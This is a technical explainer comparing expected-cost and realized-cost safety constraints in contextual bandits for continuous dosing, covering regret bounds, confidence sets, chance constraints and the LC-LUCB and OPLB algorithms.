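# Realized-cost and expected-cost safety constraints in contextual bandits with continuous actions

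## Background: learning a dose from rewards and costs

A contextual bandit is an algorithm that learns by repeatedly making the same kind of decision. Drug dosing is a standard example. For each new patient, the algorithm receives test results, sets a dose, and then records the resulting benefit and harm. An expected-cost constraint permits any dose whose harm, averaged over the ways such a patient might respond, stays below a threshold. A realized-cost constraint permits only doses that keep the individual patient's harm below the threshold, except with a small probability that the designer sets in advance.

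If patients responded exactly as predicted, a limit on average harm and a limit on the harm that occurs would permit the same doses. The less predictable the response, the more the two limits differ. Most work on safe bandits limits the average. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) limits the harm that occurs, for a dose that can take any value between 0 and 1. It proposes an algorithm called High-Probability Constrained UCB (HP-UCB). Both approaches build on the same theory of bandits.

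### One patient, one dose, one outcome

The term "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a gambler facing several slot machines that look identical but pay differently. The original application was medical trials that would produce useful data while doing as little harm as possible to the patients.

A contextual bandit has an advantage over the gambler, because it sees something about the case before it chooses. Each of its T rounds goes like this:

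1. The learner sees a context X, a list of d numbers that describes the patient (blood pressure, oxygen saturation, laboratory results).
2. The learner picks an action, here a dose α between 0 and 1.
3. The learner sees a reward R and a cost C, the benefit and the harm of that dose in that patient.

The algorithm must learn a policy, a rule that maps contexts to doses, because a dose that suits one patient may be useless or dangerous for another.

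In step 3, the learner does not find out what a different dose would have done. Some other repeated decisions provide more feedback. Slivkins points out that an investor who buys one stock can still look up how all the others moved, and that a shop which makes a sale learns that the customer would also have paid any lower price. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Kanrar, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes each participant by a complete profile of potential outcomes, with one efficacy reading and one safety reading for every dose in the trial, but only one pair of readings is ever observed per participant. The learner therefore has to explore, choosing some doses partly to learn their effects. If it always gives 0.3, it never learns whether 0.6 would have been better or worse.

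*Efficient Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (Majzoubi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes contextual bandits as one-step reinforcement learning. Each round counts separately, so the learner gets no credit for a dose that makes later rounds easier. This simplification is reasonable when each round involves a different patient, but less so when the same patient receives repeated doses.

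### From a list of doses to a continuous dose

Trials usually choose from a short list of options. Kanrar and colleagues illustrate their algorithm with a design that has a placebo and five doses, and the algorithm fits a separate formula for each option. This approach stops working when the list is long. *Interactive Machine Learning*, a 2025 work on learning with many actions, states that the theoretical guarantees of general contextual bandit algorithms become vacuous when the action space is large. A dose that can take any value between 0 and 1 offers infinitely many actions. So do two further examples from Majzoubi and colleagues, the fan speeds in a data centre and the rate at which a computer sends packets.

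An obvious remedy is to choose only from a grid of doses. Suppose the mean rewards of any two doses differ by at most L times the distance between them (a Lipschitz condition). A grid with spacing ε contains about 1/ε doses. Good algorithms for K separate options lose about √(KT) in total reward over T rounds, which is about √(T/ε) here. If the best dose falls between two grid points, the algorithm loses up to another Lε per round, or LεT in total. A finer grid reduces this second loss but increases the first. The total loss is smallest when ε is near T^(−1/3), and it then grows like T^(2/3).

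Slivkins proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case if it knows only that the reward is smooth. The reward might be flat except for one small bump, and the learner would have to search interval by interval to find it. *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (2019) gives a matching T^(2/3) guarantee for learners that see contexts.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, T^(2/3) is 10,000 over a million rounds, while √T is 1,000. The learner needs more information about how outcomes depend on the dose to get down to √T.

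### Linear rewards and costs

Dragazis and Pacchiano supply that knowledge as a dose-response curve. They write the two outcomes as

R = g(α) · (⟨X, θ⟩ + η)

C = g(α) · (⟨X, μ⟩ + ξ)

The inner product ⟨X, θ⟩ multiplies each of the d numbers in the context by a weight and adds up the results. The weights θ (for reward) and μ (for cost) are the same for all patients, and the learner does not know them. High inflammatory markers might raise ⟨X, θ⟩ and poor kidney function might raise ⟨X, μ⟩, so a patient with both would stand to benefit and suffer a lot from the drug. The terms η and ξ are mean-zero noise, which covers whatever the context leaves out, such as unrecorded physiology and measurement error. The learner knows the curve g, which rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1.

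The expected cost of a dose is g(α)⟨X, μ⟩, the cost averaged over the noise. The realized cost is C, which includes the noise. The threshold τ is the highest cost that counts as safe. At the start, the learner knows neither the expected cost nor the realized cost of a dose. Its estimate of the expected cost becomes more accurate with more data, but it can never predict the noise ξ for the next patient.

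Limits on realized costs are already familiar in medicine. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (2026) treats harm as a graded measurement and defines the target as the highest dose at which the probability of reaching a toxicity threshold remains acceptable.

In the equations above, g(α) also multiplies the noise, so a larger dose has a less predictable outcome. The closest earlier model, in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024), also uses inner products with unknown weights, but it puts the same bound on the noise for every action and limits the expected cost.

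Because the curve g is known, the learner can divide the cost of any nonzero dose by g(α) to get ⟨X, μ⟩ + ξ, which doesn't depend on the dose. An outcome at one dose is therefore evidence about all the others, and the learner has d weights to estimate for reward and d for cost, however many doses there are. In the model of Kanrar and colleagues, by contrast, every option has its own intercept and slopes, so six options and ten covariates require 66 coefficients for efficacy and another 66 for safety.

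This saving depends on the doubtful assumption that every patient shares the same curve and that the curve is known beforehand. Dragazis and Pacchiano suggest it could come from earlier studies. The algebra also implies that the learner gains as much information from a dose of 0.01 as from a full dose. That is hard to believe if part of the noise is measurement error, since we wouldn't expect measurement error to shrink with the dose.

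### Regret

Regret measures what the learner loses by having to learn. Imagine a policy that knows θ and μ from the start and gives every patient the best dose that the safety limit permits. Call that dose α° and the learner's own choice α. The regret is then the sum, over all T rounds, of

[g(α°) − g(α)] · ⟨X, θ⟩

This sum uses only expected rewards, so lucky and unlucky outcomes do not affect it directly. The average loss per patient shrinks towards zero if regret grows like √T, but not if regret grows in proportion to T.

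Regret compares the learner with an ideal policy that obeys the same limit, so a stricter limit lowers the reward of both and may hardly change the difference between them. An algorithm under a very strict limit can therefore have tiny regret and still do its patients little good. The benefit lost to a safety rule has to be measured separately, by comparing the best policies under different rules.

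### Confidence sets and optimism

The learner estimates θ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty λ that keeps the estimate stable while data are scarce. It also keeps a matrix V, equal to λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of XXᵀ over past rounds, as a record of which kinds of context have come up and how often. Around the estimate θ̂ lies a confidence set, an ellipsoid that contains every θ′ with

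(θ′ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ′ − θ̂) ≤ β²

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, give the standard choice of the width β. For vectors X of length at most 1, it is

β = κ√(2 log(1/δ′) + d log(1 + T/(dλ))) + S√λ

where κ is the scale of the noise and S is an upper bound on the length of θ. With this width, the true θ lies inside the set in every round, except with probability δ′. The result takes some proving, because an adaptive learner's past outcomes influence what it tries next and its data points are therefore not independent. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, found a way to handle the dependence and obtained sets that hold at all rounds at once.

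For a patient with context X, the set gives a margin of β√(XᵀV⁻¹X) on either side of the predicted benefit. If all n earlier patients had this context and X has length 1, the square root equals 1/√(λ + n). With λ = 1, 99 such patients cut the square root to a tenth of its starting value. The margin is still wide for a patient whose context is unlike any before, however long the learner has been running.

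Optimism uses these margins to explore: the learner chooses the action that would be best under the most favourable θ in the set. If the predicted benefit per unit of dose is −0.1, with a margin of 0.3, the optimistic value is 0.2, so the learner treats the patient. Either the drug helps, or the new data lower the prediction and narrow the margin, and the learner soon stops treating similar patients.

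Optimism keeps regret low because, while the set contains the true θ, the optimistic value of the chosen action is at least as high as the true value of the best action. The regret of the round is therefore no larger than the gap between the optimistic and true values of the chosen action, which is at most twice the margin. Over T rounds the square-root factors add up to at most roughly √(dT log T), and β is about √(d log T), so total regret is at most of order d√T log T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite this as the classical guarantee for LinUCB, the standard algorithm of this type, along with a lower bound of order d√T that holds for every algorithm in the worst case. Tighter sets shrink the margins and so lower the regret bound, and Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2023) confirm in *Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Linear Bandits Using Tail Bounds for Martingale Mixtures* that they also improve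 results in practice.

For costs, a cautious learner does the opposite and uses the least favourable μ in the set, an approach called pessimism. Pessimism relies more heavily than optimism on the set containing the true μ. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that LinUCB's average regret shrinks to zero with any fixed positive width, provided that the set of available actions has a smoothly curved boundary. Some such condition is necessary, because on a polygon regret can grow in proportion to T if the width is too small. In their experiments, average regret shrank even when the ellipsoids missed the true parameter in most rounds. A learner that misjudges rewards can sometimes recover because later data correct it. But if the true μ for costs lies outside the set, the learner may approve a dose that is too high, and a patient receives it in that same round.

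### How far the noise can reach

Confidence sets deal with the unknown weights. A limit on realized cost also needs a bound on ξ, and the usual assumption is that the noise is sub-Gaussian, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution of known scale κ. Formally, for every real number s,

E[exp(sξ)] ≤ exp(s²κ²/2)

Normal noise with standard deviation κ satisfies this with equality. Any bounded, mean-zero noise satisfies it for a large enough κ. Noise with an exponential tail does not satisfy it for any κ.

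A bound on large deviations follows in two steps. For positive s, the noise reaches ε exactly when exp(sξ) reaches exp(sε), and Markov's inequality caps the probability of that at exp(s²κ²/2 − sε). The choice s = ε/κ² makes the cap as small as possible:

P(ξ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−ε²/2κ²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that the noise stays below κ√(2 log(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. The violation probability δ is the tolerated chance that noise pushes the realized cost over its limit. A separate parameter, δ′, is the tolerated chance that the confidence sets do not contain the true weights.

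The bound is loose. At ε = 2κ it allows a probability of up to 13.5%, whereas a normal variable lands more than two standard deviations above its mean only 2.3% of the time. At 3κ the figures are 1.1% and 0.13%. Dragazis and Pacchiano accept the loose bound because they assume the noise distribution is unknown. They note that if the noise were normal with known variance, one could use exact quantiles instead.

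### A running example

A stripped-down case is enough to compare the two limits in numbers. All patients are alike and the dose-response curve is a straight line, so that g(α) = α, and ⟨X, θ⟩ and ⟨X, μ⟩ both equal 1. The cost of a dose is

cost = dose × (1 + noise)

with noise scale κ = 0.5 and threshold τ = 0.5. Each unit of dose brings a reward of 1.

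## What a cost limit can mean

In the running example, a dose of 0.5 has an expected cost of 0.5, so it meets an expected-cost limit of 0.5. But if the noise is symmetric around zero, as normal noise is, half of the patients who receive this dose have a cost above 0.5. Whether the dose counts as safe depends on what the designer averages over before comparing the cost with the limit.

A designer can average the cost over the noise in one outcome, over rounds, over patients, or over the algorithm's random choices. Each kind of averaging lets low costs offset high ones. In the table below, m(X, α) is the expected cost of dose α in context X, which equals g(α)⟨X, μ⟩ in the linear model. The budget for the total cost over T rounds is Tτ.

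| Constraint | Formula | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, each round and context | m(Xₜ, αₜ) ≤ τ for every t | Costs above τ for half of the patients, or more |
| Expected cost, averaged over contexts | E[m(X, α)] ≤ τ, with the average taken over X | An expected cost of 2τ for half of the patients, if the rest have none |
| Expected total cost | E[C₁ + … + C_T] ≤ Tτ | One round at 100τ among 99 rounds at zero |
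| Chance constraint, each round | P(Cₜ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ for every t, given Xₜ and αₜ | About δT exceedances, of any size |
| Joint chance constraint | P(Cₜ ≤ τ in all T rounds) ≥ 1 − δ | A probability δ that many rounds go wrong together |
| Chance constraint on the total | P(C₁ + … + C_T ≤ Tτ) ≥ 1 − δ | Single rounds far above τ |

### Frequent exceedance and rare disaster

In general, neither an expected-cost limit nor a chance constraint implies the other. A dose that costs 1.01τ for 99 patients in 100 and nothing for the remaining one has a mean cost of 0.9999τ, so it satisfies the expected-cost limit even though it exceeds the threshold τ 99% of the time. A dose that costs nothing for 99 patients and 1,000τ for the last satisfies a chance constraint with δ = 0.01, but its mean cost is ten times the limit.

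The first problem is easy to find in realistic simulations. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, compared treatment and maintenance strategies whose mean costs were all within budget. Several of them still had more than a 20% chance of exceeding the budget.

For costs that are never negative, Markov's inequality gives a link:

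P(C ≥ τ) ≤ E[C]/τ

An expected cost of at most δτ therefore guarantees the chance constraint. This condition is very strict, since with δ = 0.01 the mean has to stay below a hundredth of the threshold. Conversely, if the cost can never exceed some maximum M ≥ τ, a dose that meets the chance constraint has a mean cost of at most (1 − δ)τ + δM. With M = 2τ and δ = 0.01, this bound is 1.01τ. A dose can therefore meet the chance constraint and still have a huge mean cost only if a huge cost is possible.

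Dragazis and Pacchiano's model rules out the second problem. Their rule adds a noise margin to the expected cost and requires the sum to stay below τ, so every dose that satisfies it also satisfies the expected-cost limit. The exact chance constraint is also stricter than the expected-cost limit whenever the noise is symmetric and δ is below one half, because any dose that meets it has a median cost of at most τ, and the median equals the mean.

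A designer who worries about how far costs exceed the limit can constrain the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst δ share of outcomes. Kim and Jang point out that this average is at least as large as the cost level that outcomes exceed with probability δ, so keeping it below τ guarantees the chance constraint. It is also at least as large as the overall mean, so the expected-cost limit holds too. For the dose with the one-in-a-hundred disaster, this average is 1,000 times τ.

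### Every patient or the average patient

An average over contexts is the weakest form of expected-cost limit, because low costs for one group of patients can offset high costs for another. Methods for training language models often use it. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) started with a limit on the harm of every response to every prompt, found it hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, and replaced it with a limit on average harm.

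Some later work limits the cost of each answer. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-prompt example in which the answers have costs of −10 and 5 and the limit is zero. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though its second answer is unsafe. The paper's method averages only the positive part of each cost, max(C, 0), so safe answers cannot offset unsafe ones. This average is zero only if the probability of an unsafe answer is zero. One experiment began with a model that already met the average limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not help, but training on the positive part reduced the number of unsafe answers. Because the method works through a penalty during training, it does not guarantee that the next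 answer will be safe.

Many methods still limit the average cost because, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains, it is hard to bound the cost of every possible response. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF as limiting expected cost and lists follow-up methods that replace this limit, including one that constrains the distribution of costs.

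### Each round separately or all rounds together

A per-round chance constraint allows a violation with probability up to δ in every round, so the expected number of violations over T rounds can be as high as δT. At δ = 0.01, that is 100 violations over 10,000 rounds. If the noise is also independent across rounds, the chance of at least one violation can reach 63% after 100 rounds and above 99.99% after 1,000. Dragazis and Pacchiano ask whether an algorithm can control realized cost "at every round with high probability", which a reader could take for a joint guarantee over all rounds, but their formula constrains each round separately.

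The union bound converts a per-round guarantee into a joint one. The probability that at least one round goes wrong is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the rounds are independent, so a designer who wants a joint guarantee of 1 − δ can require 1 − δ/T in each round. With sub-Gaussian noise, T = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the noise margin κ√(2 log(T/δ)) is 4.80κ, compared with 3.03κ for a single round at the same δ. This thousandfold reduction in tolerance increases the margin by only 58%. But the calculation now depends on outcomes that occur once in 100,000 rounds, and few datasets could show whether the noise has such thin tails that far out.

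The union bound also appears in the main comparison of constraints in reinforcement learning, where an action affects later states as well as the present outcome. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) examines seven formulations and proves three relations among them. One concerns the joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state and is hard to optimize directly. That probability is at most the expected number of unsafe states visited, so a limit on the expected number is a safe substitute, though it can be very cautious. For example, if a robot falls into a ditch with probability 0.01 and stays there for 100 steps, its probability of ever being unsafe is 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1.

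The other two relations turn limits on totals into limits on single steps by setting each step's threshold to the remaining budget. A limit on expected cost at each step, with a threshold that can change over time, covers limits on expected total cost and on expected visits to unsafe states. A limit that must hold with probability one at each step, also with a changing threshold, covers probability-one limits on total cost and on each step's cost with a fixed threshold. "Expected" has a looser meaning here than in the first row of the table, because the average at each step is also taken over the states the learner might have reached by then.

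Dragazis and Pacchiano use a per-round limit on realized cost with a tolerance between zero and one, which is not among the seven. The closest of the seven is the per-step limit with probability one. If the noise in their model were normal, that limit would permit only a dose of zero, because normal noise has no upper bound and every dose above zero would have some chance of a cost above τ.

### When noise cancels in a total

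For a total cost, the number of rounds largely determines how much the choice between expected and realized cost matters. At dose 0.5 in the running example, the noise in one patient's cost has scale 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The 99% margin is 0.25 × √(2 log 100) ≈ 0.76, or 152% of the limit of 0.5.

Over n rounds with independent noise, the scale of the summed noise grows like √n, while the limit on the total grows like n. The margin as a share of the limit is therefore 152%/√n:

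| Rounds | Limit on the total | 99% noise margin | Margin as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 152% |
| 10 | 5 | 2.4 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 24 | 4.8% |

At this dose, the total over 1,000 rounds still exceeds 500 half of the time, but it has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 524. Lowering the dose by about 5% is enough to satisfy the chance constraint on the total. For long totals, a designer can therefore limit the expected cost and leave a margin of a few percent. For a single round, however, the margin is 152% of the limit, even if the learner has already treated a million patients and knows μ almost perfectly.

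The cancellation depends on the stages being independent. Kim and Jang show this with two stages that each cost 0 or 1 with equal probability. The total exceeds a budget of 1 with probability 1/4 if the stages are independent, and 1/2 if one coin toss decides both costs. The mean total is 1 in both cases, and each stage's cost has the same distribution. With h stages and a budget of h − 1, the probability is 1/2ʰ for independent stages and still 1/2 for a single coin toss.

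The noise is plausibly independent across different patients, but it is not independent across repeated doses to one patient who clears the drug slowly. In the extreme case where one draw of the noise applies to all 1,000 rounds, the margin stays at 152% of the limit.

Limiting the total cost is also appropriate only when costs add up for the same person or resource. Kim and Jang's examples include a lifetime limit on a patient's exposure and a budget of crew-hours for maintenance. When each decision affects a different patient, a low average cost across 1,000 patients does not protect a patient who has a toxic reaction.

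### What "with high probability" refers to

Limits on expected cost often hold "with high probability", which is easy to mistake for a guarantee about realized cost. Pacchiano and colleagues require the expected cost to stay below τ in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ, which Dragazis and Pacchiano call δ′, is the chance that the confidence sets miss the true weights, and it does not depend on the noise in the next outcome. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) uses the phrase in the same way, for constraints on expected cost that must hold in every round.

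A guarantee of this kind at 99.9% can hold even if the cost exceeds the threshold in half of all rounds. In the running example, exceedances become more common as the learner improves. At first, a pessimistic estimate of μ keeps the dose low. As the confidence set shrinks, the dose rises towards 0.5, where half of the patients have a cost above the threshold.

The same reading applies to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025). Its procedure tests a trained language model on held-out data and returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on its average harm is below the limit. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. The bound is the sample mean plus a multiple of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the harm scores and n is the number of test answers. With 10,000 answers, s/√n is a hundredth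 of s. The added term accounts for error in the estimated average, while the harm of individual answers still varies with standard deviation s.

That allowance is useful even for a limit on the mean. According to Kim and Jang, a designer who omits it and picks the best strategy among those whose estimated mean cost fits the budget will tend to pick strategies whose cost estimates are too low by chance.

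Pacchiano and colleagues add to the confusion by relaxing their "high probability" constraint to one "in expectation", although both versions limit expected cost. The relaxed version also averages over the algorithm's random choice of action. In the running example, it would permit a coin toss between a dose of 0 and a dose of 1. The average expected cost equals the limit of 0.5, but half of the patients receive a dose whose expected cost is twice the limit.

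Under Dragazis and Pacchiano's rule, the probability that the realized cost exceeds τ in any given round is at most δ + δ′, by the union bound. Violations caused by noise that is independent between patients are scattered across rounds, but a confidence set that misses the true weights can make the dose too high for many patients in a row.

### Exceedance as a cost of 0 or 1

A chance constraint is itself an expected-cost constraint on a different cost. Let Z equal 1 if C is above τ and 0 otherwise. The mean of Z is the probability of exceedance, so

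P(C ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ is the same condition as E[Z] ≤ δ.

Any method that limits an expected cost could in principle be applied to Z, with δ as the threshold, and many toxicity trials already record harm as yes or no. The equivalence also holds for total cost. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) include the remaining budget in the state, so that they can calculate the probability of exceeding the budget step by step, as they would an expected cost.

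However, Z discards most of the data. A cost of 0.99τ and a cost of zero both count as 0, although the first is a warning. If δ is small, the learner also sees almost only zeros. When the true exceedance rate is 1%, 100 rounds contain no exceedance 37% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 rounds without an exceedance at the same dose and in the same context, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 2,995. The informative observations are the exceedances, each of which harms a patient.

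Lu and Yi's guarantee has a similar drawback. The number of samples it needs grows like 1/ρ², where the safety gap ρ is the tolerated violation probability δ minus their benchmark policy's violation probability. They prove that no method can avoid this term in the worst case. Since a probability cannot be negative, ρ is at most δ, so δ = 0.01 makes 1/ρ² at least 10,000.

A further problem in the linear model is that expected cost is linear in the context, but the probability of exceedance generally isn't. This probability stays near zero while ⟨X, μ⟩ is small, rises as the expected cost approaches the threshold, and levels off near one. The learner can divide C by g(α) to turn an observation at one dose into evidence about another, but it can't do this with Z.

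Dragazis and Pacchiano avoid these difficulties by estimating the mean from the full size of every recorded cost and deriving the tail from the assumed noise scale κ. They therefore need far less data, but their guarantee depends on the accuracy of κ.

### Harm or a bad reading

A realized-cost limit should distinguish between the two parts of the noise ξ, unrecorded physiology and measurement error. If a laboratory test for liver damage reads too high, the error itself does not harm the patient. If all of the noise came from the test, every patient at dose 0.5 would have a true cost of exactly 0.5, and none would exceed the threshold, even though half of the readings would. Limiting the recorded cost would then lower the dose and the benefit without preventing any harm. Expected cost would be the right target in that case, whereas realized cost is the right target when the outcomes themselves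 vary.

Most applications will have both real variation and test error. If the two are independent and normal, with scales 0.3 and 0.4 respectively, their sum has scale 0.5, as in the running example, because 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5². The 99% margin for actual harm at dose 0.5 is then 91% of the limit. Using the recorded noise would give a margin of 152% of the limit, two-thirds larger than the patients' safety requires.

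The designer can't estimate this split from one reading per patient. Two tests of the same blood sample differ only by test error, so a modest number of repeat tests would give an estimate of the 0.4 and, by subtraction, of the 0.3. Test error still makes the learner's estimate of μ less accurate, so the full 0.5 belongs in the width of the confidence set, even when only 0.3 belongs in the noise margin.

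## Enforcing a limit on expected cost in every round

The established way to keep expected cost below τ in every round combines pessimism about cost with optimism about reward. In each round, the learner rules out every action whose expected cost could plausibly exceed τ, then picks the remaining action with the highest plausible reward. Dragazis and Pacchiano modify this method to limit realized cost and use the expected-cost version as their baseline.

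Most of this literature describes an action as a vector x of d numbers, with expected reward ⟨x, θ⟩ and expected cost ⟨x, μ⟩. Setting x = g(α)X gives the expected reward and cost of the dose model, so the doses available for one patient correspond to a straight line from the zero vector to X.

### Early methods

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) apparently gave the first regret guarantee under a per-round safety limit. Its algorithm first explores by trying random actions from a small set that would be safe under any weights up to a known maximum length. For example, if a designer knows that a full dose has an expected cost of at most 2, and cost is proportional to dose, then every dose up to 0.25 is safe at τ = 0.5. In the exploitation phase, the algorithm builds a confidence set from these data and applies pessimism and optimism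 as above.

Exploratory rounds add regret, and after n of them the estimates are still off by about 1/√n, so the learner may have to stay about that far below the true limit in each later round. Total regret is roughly n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is near T^(2/3) and is then also of order T^(2/3). Amani and colleagues reduce regret to order √T when the expected cost of the best safe action is below the limit by a known amount, because a logarithmic number of exploratory rounds is then enough. This rarely helps with dosing, because the best safe dose is exactly at the limit if more drug brings more benefit, as in the running example.

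This learner also never observes the cost and has to infer it from the losses it is trying to minimize, through a known relation between the two. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, gave the learner a noisy cost reading after each action and dropped the separate exploration phase. Their algorithm, Safe-LTS, draws a random θ near its current estimate in each round. It then picks the action that would be best if that θ were correct, from among those that pass the pessimistic cost test. The random draws make the learner try different actions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is of order d^(3/2)√T, the same as for Thompson sampling without a safety limit.

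### LC-LUCB, step by step

Linear Constraint Linear UCB (LC-LUCB), the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, uses confidence bounds instead of random draws. It also allows the set of available actions to change from round to round, so it can handle contexts. Before the first round, the designer supplies a safe action x₀ with a known expected reward r₀ and a known expected cost c₀ below τ. Each round then has four steps:

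1. The learner estimates θ and μ by ridge regression and builds a confidence set around each estimate. Because it knows the cost of x₀, it only has to estimate μ in the other d − 1 directions.
2. For each available action, it adds a margin to the estimated cost. It keeps the actions whose cost, margin included, is at most τ. The safe action x₀ always passes.
3. For each action it has kept, it adds a margin to the estimated reward. This margin is wider than the confidence set requires, by a factor k = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀).
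4. It plays the action with the highest optimistic reward and records the actual reward and cost.

In the running example, suppose the learner estimates the cost per unit of dose correctly at 1, with a margin of 0.25. The highest dose that passes is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. When the margin has shrunk to 0.01, the learner gives 0.495.

The margin shrinks more slowly here than in Dragazis and Pacchiano's model. LC-LUCB assumes the same noise bound for every action, so a small dose produces a weak signal relative to the noise. One patient at a dose of 0.5 provides as much information about μ as 100 patients at 0.05.

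### Why the reward margin has to be wider

Pessimism about cost can trap a learner that has several options. Suppose each patient can receive only one of two drugs, with τ = 0.5 and no treatment as the safe action. Both drugs have an expected cost of 1 per unit. Drug A has a benefit of 0.8 per unit and drug B a benefit of 1, so the best choice is half a unit of B. The learner knows A well, but it has only a few observations of B, and they were unlucky. It estimates B's cost at 1.5 and B's benefit at 0.5, each with a margin of 1.

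The pessimistic cost of B is 2.5 per unit, so the learner may give at most 0.2 units. With an ordinary margin, the optimistic benefit of that dose is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Half a unit of A brings 0.4, so the learner chooses A and gets no new data on B. It keeps losing 0.1 per patient until the margins are several times wider, which could take an extremely long time because they grow only with the square root of a logarithm. Here k is 5, and the wider margin raises the optimistic benefit of B to 5.5 × 0.2 = 1.1. The learner therefore tries B, and the new data correct its estimates.

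The value of k comes from a short calculation. Suppose pessimism excludes the best safe action x*, and let w be the ordinary cost margin at x*. The learner can still move from x₀ towards x* until the pessimistic cost reaches τ. If γ is the fraction of the way it gets, then

(1 − γ)/γ ≤ 2w/(τ − c₀)

The factor of 2 arises because the estimate may be too high by w and the pessimistic bound adds another w. Stopping short loses at most (1 − γ)(1 − r₀) in expected reward, since the model caps expected rewards at 1. The widening adds at least γ(k − 1)w to the optimistic reward of the point reached. With the k above, this is at least as large as the loss for every w, so the optimistic reward of the chosen action is at least the true reward of x*, as the standard regret proof requires.

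Moradipari and colleagues simulated a case in which Safe-LTS had lower regret than both a plain confidence-bound method and a widened one. Pacchiano and colleagues later proved that widening is enough. In their simulations with ten-dimensional actions, LC-LUCB had lower regret than Safe-LTS at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

### Why the learner needs a safe action in advance

The limit applies from the first round, when the learner has no data, so the learner needs at least one action x₀ that the designer already knows to be safe, such as a standard treatment or a company's current policy. Its expected cost c₀ must be strictly below τ, because the learner explores by moving a little way from x₀ and needs room for error. The difference τ − c₀ is called the safety gap. The designer does not have to know c₀ or the expected reward r₀ of x₀ exactly. If they are unknown, the learner first repeats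 x₀ until it has estimated both, which takes longer when the safety gap is small.

Besides a known safe action x₀, LC-LUCB requires that the learner can move gradually from x₀ towards any other available action, a property called star-convexity. A continuous dose has this property, but a list of five unrelated drugs at fixed doses does not. If one of the drugs is known to be safe, giving it provides no information about the other four, so the learner can only find out whether another drug is safe by giving it to a patient. Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can meet a per-action limit in that setting.

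Dragazis and Pacchiano's model includes a known safe action, because a dose of zero has zero cost by definition. They nonetheless present needing no prior knowledge of a safe action as an advantage of their method. Assigning zero cost to a zero dose is reasonable if cost means side effects. But if withholding the drug can harm the patient, and the cost is supposed to include that harm, zero is no longer a safe starting point.

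### The price in regret

With high probability, the regret of LC-LUCB is at most of order

(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · d√T

ignoring logarithms. The factor d√T is the usual regret of a linear bandit without a safety limit. The fraction is the additional price of safety. Its numerator is the most reward that the safe action could be giving up, and its denominator is the safety gap. (The paper states at one point that a smaller fraction makes learning harder, but its own bound implies the opposite.)

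In the running example, a dose of zero has r₀ = 0 and c₀ = 0, so the multiplier is 1 + 1/0.5 = 3. If the designer chose a dose of 0.4 as the safe action instead, the multiplier would be 1 + 0.6/0.1 = 7. The higher dose earns more but leaves less room to explore, and the bound gets worse.

Pacchiano and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Over a long enough run, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of the larger of

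d√T and (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)²

Intuitively, the square arises because the learner can safely change the expected cost near x₀ only by about τ − c₀, and detecting such a small change through the noise takes about 1/(τ − c₀)² rounds. Each of those rounds can lose up to 1 − r₀. If the safety gap τ − c₀ is as small as 1/√T (0.001 over a million rounds), regret can grow in proportion to T.

The upper and lower bounds can be far apart. For example, with d = 5, a million rounds, r₀ = 0.5 and a safety gap of 0.01, both terms of the lower bound equal 5,000, while the upper bound is 255,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. So it isn't clear how much of the additional regret is unavoidable.

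### OPLB: limiting the average over random choices

*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) introduced Optimistic-Pessimistic Linear Bandit (OPLB), which is older and more permissive than the related LC-LUCB. In each round, OPLB chooses a probability for each available action and draws one accordingly. Only the expected cost averaged over these probabilities has to stay within τ, so an individual action's expected cost can exceed τ.

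The relaxation is meant to allow more reward, since limits on every action often make a learner overly cautious. The gain depends on the available actions. In the running example the relaxation gains nothing, because a coin toss between doses of 0 and 1 has the same expected reward as a dose of 0.5. But if the drug comes only as a full tablet, a limit on every action rules out treatment, whereas OPLB can give the tablet to half of the patients, for an average reward of 0.5.

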